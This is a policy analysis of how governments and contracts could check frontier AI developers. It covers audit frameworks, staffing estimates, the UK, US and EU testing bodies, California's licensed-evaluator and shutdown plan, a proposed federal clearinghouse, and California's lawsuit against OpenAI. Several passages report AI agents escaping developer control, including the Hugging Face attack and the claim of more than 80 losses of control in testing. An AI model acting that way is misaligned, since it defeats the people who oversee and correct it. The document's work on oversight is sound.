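AI developers could fix more of the problems with private evaluation by contract, without waiting for a law. Companies joined the Bangladesh Accord voluntarily, but courts could enforce it once they had signed. Under a similar contract, AI developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue and let an independent board assign the evaluators. If the fund needed $100 million a year, a developer with 40 percent of the combined revenue would pay $40 million, regardless of who evaluated it or what they found. The board could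 also set the same terms of access for every developer, so that opening its records would not put a developer at a disadvantage. The contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and companies hiding serious problems would have the strongest reason not to sign.

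## Public bodies and laws for checking AI developers

A law can bind developers that would never sign a contract, but someone still has to do the checks it requires. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked which of those checks governments should do themselves. They compared nine existing audit regimes. One covers large online platforms in the European Union. The other eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

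### Which checks the state should do itself

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different bodies can do these jobs. A government could write a test, let a private firm run it, and then decide for itself whether the model passed. To settle who should do what, they propose three steps:

- Criticality: ask how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify the developer's claims, and how much harm leaked information could do. If the answers are worrying, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
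- Efficiency: ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them, and how many audits there will be.
- Suitable auditors: choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

In black-box testing, the evaluator only sends the model questions and reads its answers. Many firms can give a model the same multiple-choice exam, and little harm follows if the results leak. In white-box testing, the evaluator examines the model's internal workings, and grey-box testing falls in between. If evaluators use this deeper access to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, their notes could help an attacker. There is also no standard method for checking whether they did the work well.

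Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in sensitive tests that need deep access. They would leave governance audits, many security audits and simple black-box tests to private firms, while the state accredits the auditors and punishes bad work. This division could change over time. In several of the industries they studied, public bodies learned enough from their access to write standards, and private auditors later took over some of the work.

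The argument depends on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including risk, sensitivity of information and market concentration, and averaged the ratings. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and company accounts 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, below power-grid cybersecurity, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the risks are mild could follow the same three steps and conclude that private audits are enough.

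The study also describes how governments divide the work, but it doesn't measure how well each arrangement performs. Aviation counts as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing.

#### How many people the work needs

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing by counting the officials who audit each industry and scaling the number to the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. For example, they put the FAA's relevant staff at about 1,820 and the aircraft industry's revenue at $63 billion. That is 29 officials per billion dollars, or about 720 for the AI industry.

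| Audit regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity, power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Researchers concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public AI auditors, but called their estimates rough. They acknowledged that revenue is a poor guide to the number needed, since a developer can double its sales without releasing more models.

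The figure for company accounts is also misleading because Stein and colleagues counted two people at the SEC who handle the PCAOB's appointments and budget, but not the PCAOB's own staff of more than 800. Including them would raise the scaled figure to about 140. Supervising private auditors still takes many officials, though perhaps fewer than doing the audits.

In a separate estimate, Stein and colleagues think that if the risks prove serious, each of four demanding kinds of model test could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. The four kinds are attacks by outside experts, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. One model would need 40 to 400 person-months of work, and an agency that tested ten models a year would need between 33 and 333 people for these tests alone.

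### What public bodies can do now

#### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but it can't make a developer hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities through this voluntary access, and it has attracted skilled people despite paying less than private companies.

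The goodwill British testers relied on proved fragile in September 2026, after the White House reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from them until American officials had reviewed the models. AISI disclosed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI could again test the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

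Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the British government had tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticised the minister's plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

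In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety, including the continued lack of a legal right of access to models. The others include having no power to halt a model, no independent verification of developers' claims, and insufficient controls on what companies do with models before release. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, so developers are not obliged to act if AISI's assessment is worse than their own.

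Britain would find a right of access hard to enforce, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. It could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer might withdraw from the British market or delay its launch there.

#### The United States

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.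 Without the framework, outsiders can't tell how demanding a reviewed model's tests were.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has a role in this framework. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the centre's budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If each employee cost 250,000 dollars, including computing and overheads, this budget would pay for 40 people, far fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues envisaged.

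The government hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" that month to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

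The British episode suggests that an administration can influence developers without formal powers. The June order does not let the administration decide who may test a model, but after its reported request, the British lost access to at least one. The same pressure could make a developer delay an unsafe release, but here it reduced the number of independent testers.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. The AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the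 model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Staffing limits the Office too. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, but many promote research and the use of AI or work on other parts of the Act. The Act also mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it is doubtful whether the Office could have examined it.

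### State laws and bills in Congress

California's main AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, relies largely on developers to evaluate themselves. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report to which Ziosi (2026) contributed, defends this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, because rules written too early may lock in methods that don't work. But the report concludes that California needs more and better evaluators to check what developers tell the state.

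Two newer California laws cover AI evaluators. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the safety of AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to carry out both laws faster than planned (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

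A registry shows the public who the auditors are, and the state can use its standards to keep out unsuitable ones. But it does not require developers to be audited. In November, the governor's office presented mandatory, continuing outside checks as a new proposal, which implies that developers did not yet have to undergo them.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. This gives auditors a reliable market and a reason to train staff now. If developers can choose their auditors, Illinois will probably need a public body to inspect those auditors, as the PCAOB inspects the auditors of public companies. California's standards could help if Illinois accepted only auditors who met them.

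Two bills in Congress would assign the checking of AI developers to different evaluators. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require independent audits, which would keep the checking outside the government. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models. The NSA has staff with security clearances, secure computers and long experience finding weaknesses in software, so it meets most of the criteria that Stein and colleagues set for sensitive work.

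But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems for intelligence. A model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous to the public but useful to the agency, so the NSA might be tempted to keep quiet about what it learns. It also usually works in secret, so its approval would tell outsiders little about which tests the model had passed. The agency would be a better choice for hacking and weapons tests than for checking whether a developer keeps its safety promises.

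Neither bill had become law by the end of 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

### California's plan for licensed evaluators

In November 2026 California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations for new state laws. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the state's emergency office and four outside experts. One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, has long argued that governments should license private regulators for AI.

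The plan would license verification organizations as evaluators. The state would set baseline standards, and the evaluators would develop tests from them and run those tests throughout a model's training and use. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California could revoke the licence of any evaluator that lacked independence or expertise. The evaluators would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

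Unredacted findings would be a large improvement on the agreements OpenAI signed that month, which restrict what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with staff. Under the California plan, an evaluator could report what an engineer told it to the state, so someone with legal powers would see the information even if the public did not.

The plan is more tentative about who chooses the evaluator, asking California only to "consider" having state officials assign the work. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they can keep working with them. METR takes no fees from developers, so paying evaluators from a public fund would not remove this pressure. State assignment would remove much of it, and assignment was part of the package of reforms that made auditors in Gujarat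 more honest.

Another recommendation is to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. A drawback is that developers would pay a larger surcharge for a thorough audit than for a cheap one. At 10 percent, the surcharge would add $5 million to a $50 million audit but only $500,000 to a $5 million audit. A levy based on each developer's revenue would raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

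#### Reporting and shutdown

Developers currently have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the plan would cut this to 48 hours. It would also extend legal protection for whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. Faster reports would help other developers and evaluators check their own systems. However, the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it would not speed up discovery, which was the slow part for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

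The most disputed proposal is an emergency shutdown power. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Developers would also have to show in advance that they could shut their models down.

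The usefulness of this power depends on what the state would be stopping. Suppose an attack would cost 10 billion dollars and a shutdown would certainly prevent it. If halting a popular model for a day costs its users 100 million dollars, the order is worthwhile when the chance of the attack is above 1 percent. If the model is still in testing and a halt costs only 1 million dollars, the threshold is 0.01 percent. The requirement for compelling evidence probably sets a much higher bar than either. This protects developers from nervous officials, but it may stop the state from acting on early signs like the ones OpenAI saw in May.

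The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. In CalMatters' report, neither mentioned letting the state assign evaluators.

### A federal clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes that Congress create a body to accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI developers and choose which auditor examines which system. That last power is central to the proposal. Developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor could not lose its next job by displeasing one of them. The Senate voted for a similar board for credit ratings in 2010, but Congress later replaced it with a study.

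The clearinghouse would accredit only auditors that met minimum standards, so a company could not join just by calling itself an expert. It would also use the fees to help new auditors enter the market, which would give it more firms to choose from.

The Federation prefers this to direct testing by a federal agency partly because it expects agencies to become less independent. It cites two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. The Federation considers testing by private auditors safer if a president can control an agency's leaders.

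This only partly solves the problem, because a president who controlled the clearinghouse could have it refuse accreditation to critics or send the important audits to friendly firms. Assigning audits at random among all qualified auditors, under a published procedure, would leave less room for favouritism.

The fees would also be opt-in, so developers with something to hide could stay out, just as they could decline a voluntary contract. Congress could make membership more attractive by requiring federal agencies to buy AI only from members, but a legal requirement to join would be simpler and harder to avoid.

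The California plan and the clearinghouse would fit together fairly well. The California plan has more detailed powers to obtain findings and stop a model, while the clearinghouse better addresses the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators. A national body would also spare developers separate audits in every state, although Congress would have to agree on it first.

### Objections and replies

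Critics of public evaluators doubt that governments can hire enough experts. CAISI's small budget and the gap between public and private pay support this view. The best evidence against it is AISI, which has recruited well with about eight times as much money. Some people will accept lower pay in exchange for unusual access or out of a sense of public duty, but probably not hundreds in every country. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public bodies partly through industry fees and keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods.

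Such a pool would be small and closely connected. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge and are not improper in themselves, but they mean that evaluators and developers will often be former colleagues. Waiting periods between jobs would therefore be sensible, especially for people who have just examined a developer.

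Political direction is a more serious worry in the United States. Some critics of moving CAISI closer to the White House told AP that officials might alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The administration has a stake in the centre's findings because it wants American companies to lead the world in AI.

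Private evaluators are not necessarily safer from political interference, because a government that licenses them can threaten their licences. Requiring CAISSI to publish its methods and a summary of each result by a fixed date would be a better protection, because it would at least make interference easier to spot. Having several evaluators in different countries would also help, which is another reason to regret the loss of British access, even for a few weeks.

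Developers may also object that public checks will slow them down. Slow regulation has harmed residents of unsafe English tower blocks, and delaying an AI model might stop it from helping doctors or finding software flaws before criminals do. A fixed limit, such as the 30 days in the June order, prevents indefinite delays but doesn't reduce the work of testing. Stein and colleagues estimate that completing the four demanding kinds of test in a month would take 40 to 400 people for a single model. At the low end of that range, an agency with 40 people could barely handle one model at a time, and at the high end it would have to leave out tests.

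Evaluators could do much of this work before the last month if they followed a model through its training, as California proposes.

The main objections to private evaluators are that they lack security clearances and depend on the companies they examine. Clearances are the easier problem, since a government can grant them to outsiders. The US Defense Department already uses accredited private assessors to check many of its contractors' cybersecurity. Making evaluators independent requires changing who selects and pays them, which a registry or licence alone does not do.

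### Lawsuits and investigations

Governments have also begun to act against developers directly. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. This was the first such case by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance. It wants the court to order safer testing and make the company pay.

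NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

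No court has tested the claims yet. If the figure is right, a state investigation uncovered something that months of invited evaluations had not made public. An attorney general can demand answers and sue, while the outside team that examined the Hugging Face attack could ask only about topics it had agreed on with OpenAI.

Other state attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, and the Federal Trade Commission and members of Congress have also opened inquiries. These investigations are a poor substitute for regular evaluation because they usually start after the harm is done. But they give a developer a reason to be honest with its evaluators, since a misleading answer may later become evidence.

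### Which designs replace private evaluators

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office test models or can test them, but none has replaced the private evaluators, who still work for the developers. The American AI Security Act would add another public evaluator. California's plan and the clearinghouse would keep private evaluators but put them under public supervision. Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act also rely on auditors, and how closely they are supervised will matter as much as the requirement to hire them.

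The table rates the three public bodies, California's new laws and the two most detailed proposals on the conditions used for the historical cases. All six meet the condition "system blamed", since the incidents of 2026 involved several developers and evaluators, so the table omits it. The ratings for the proposals assume that legislators adopt them as written.

| Design | Who does the checking | Credible successor | Technical capacity | Secure funding | Access and legal powers | End of client choice | Published results |
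|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, UK | Public body | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| CAISSI, US | Public body | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| AI Office, EU | Public body or experts it appoints | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not settled |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Private evaluators | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Not settled |
| California's November plan | Licensed private evaluators | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
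| Federal clearinghouse | Assigned private auditors | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not settled |

AISI and CAISI get a "partly" rating for client choice because a developer can refuse testing but can't pick a more lenient public tester in the same country. California's plan gets the same rating because it only suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators.

No design has both a clearly credible successor and enough technical capacity, which all the historical successes had. The EU AI Office may be able to improve on both soonest because it can appoint outside experts. If it appointed METR or Apollo Research to examine a model, they would have a legal right to the access they now have to negotiate, and the developer would have no say in whether they examined its models again.
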